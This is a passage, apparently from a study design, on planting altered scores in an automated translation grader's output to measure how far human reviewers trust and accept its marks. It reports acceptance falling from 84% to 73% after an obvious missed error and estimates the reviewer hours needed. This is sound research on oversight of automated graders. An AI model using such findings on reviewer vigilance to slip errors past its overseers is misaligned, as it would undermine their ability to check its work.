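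Too many altered scores would make reviewers suspicious and spoil the result. The translators accepted 84% of the grader's marks in documents just before one with an obvious unmarked error, but only 73% in documents just after it. Mixing the altered scores into a larger number of ordinary ones would keep reviewers' trust closer to its usual level. The laboratory would also have to exclude ratings made beside altered scores from any data it uses to correct the grader.

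With 392 ratings in each of the four groups, the basic version requires 1,568 ratings. If a careful rating takes ten minutes, that is about 260 hours of reviewers' time.
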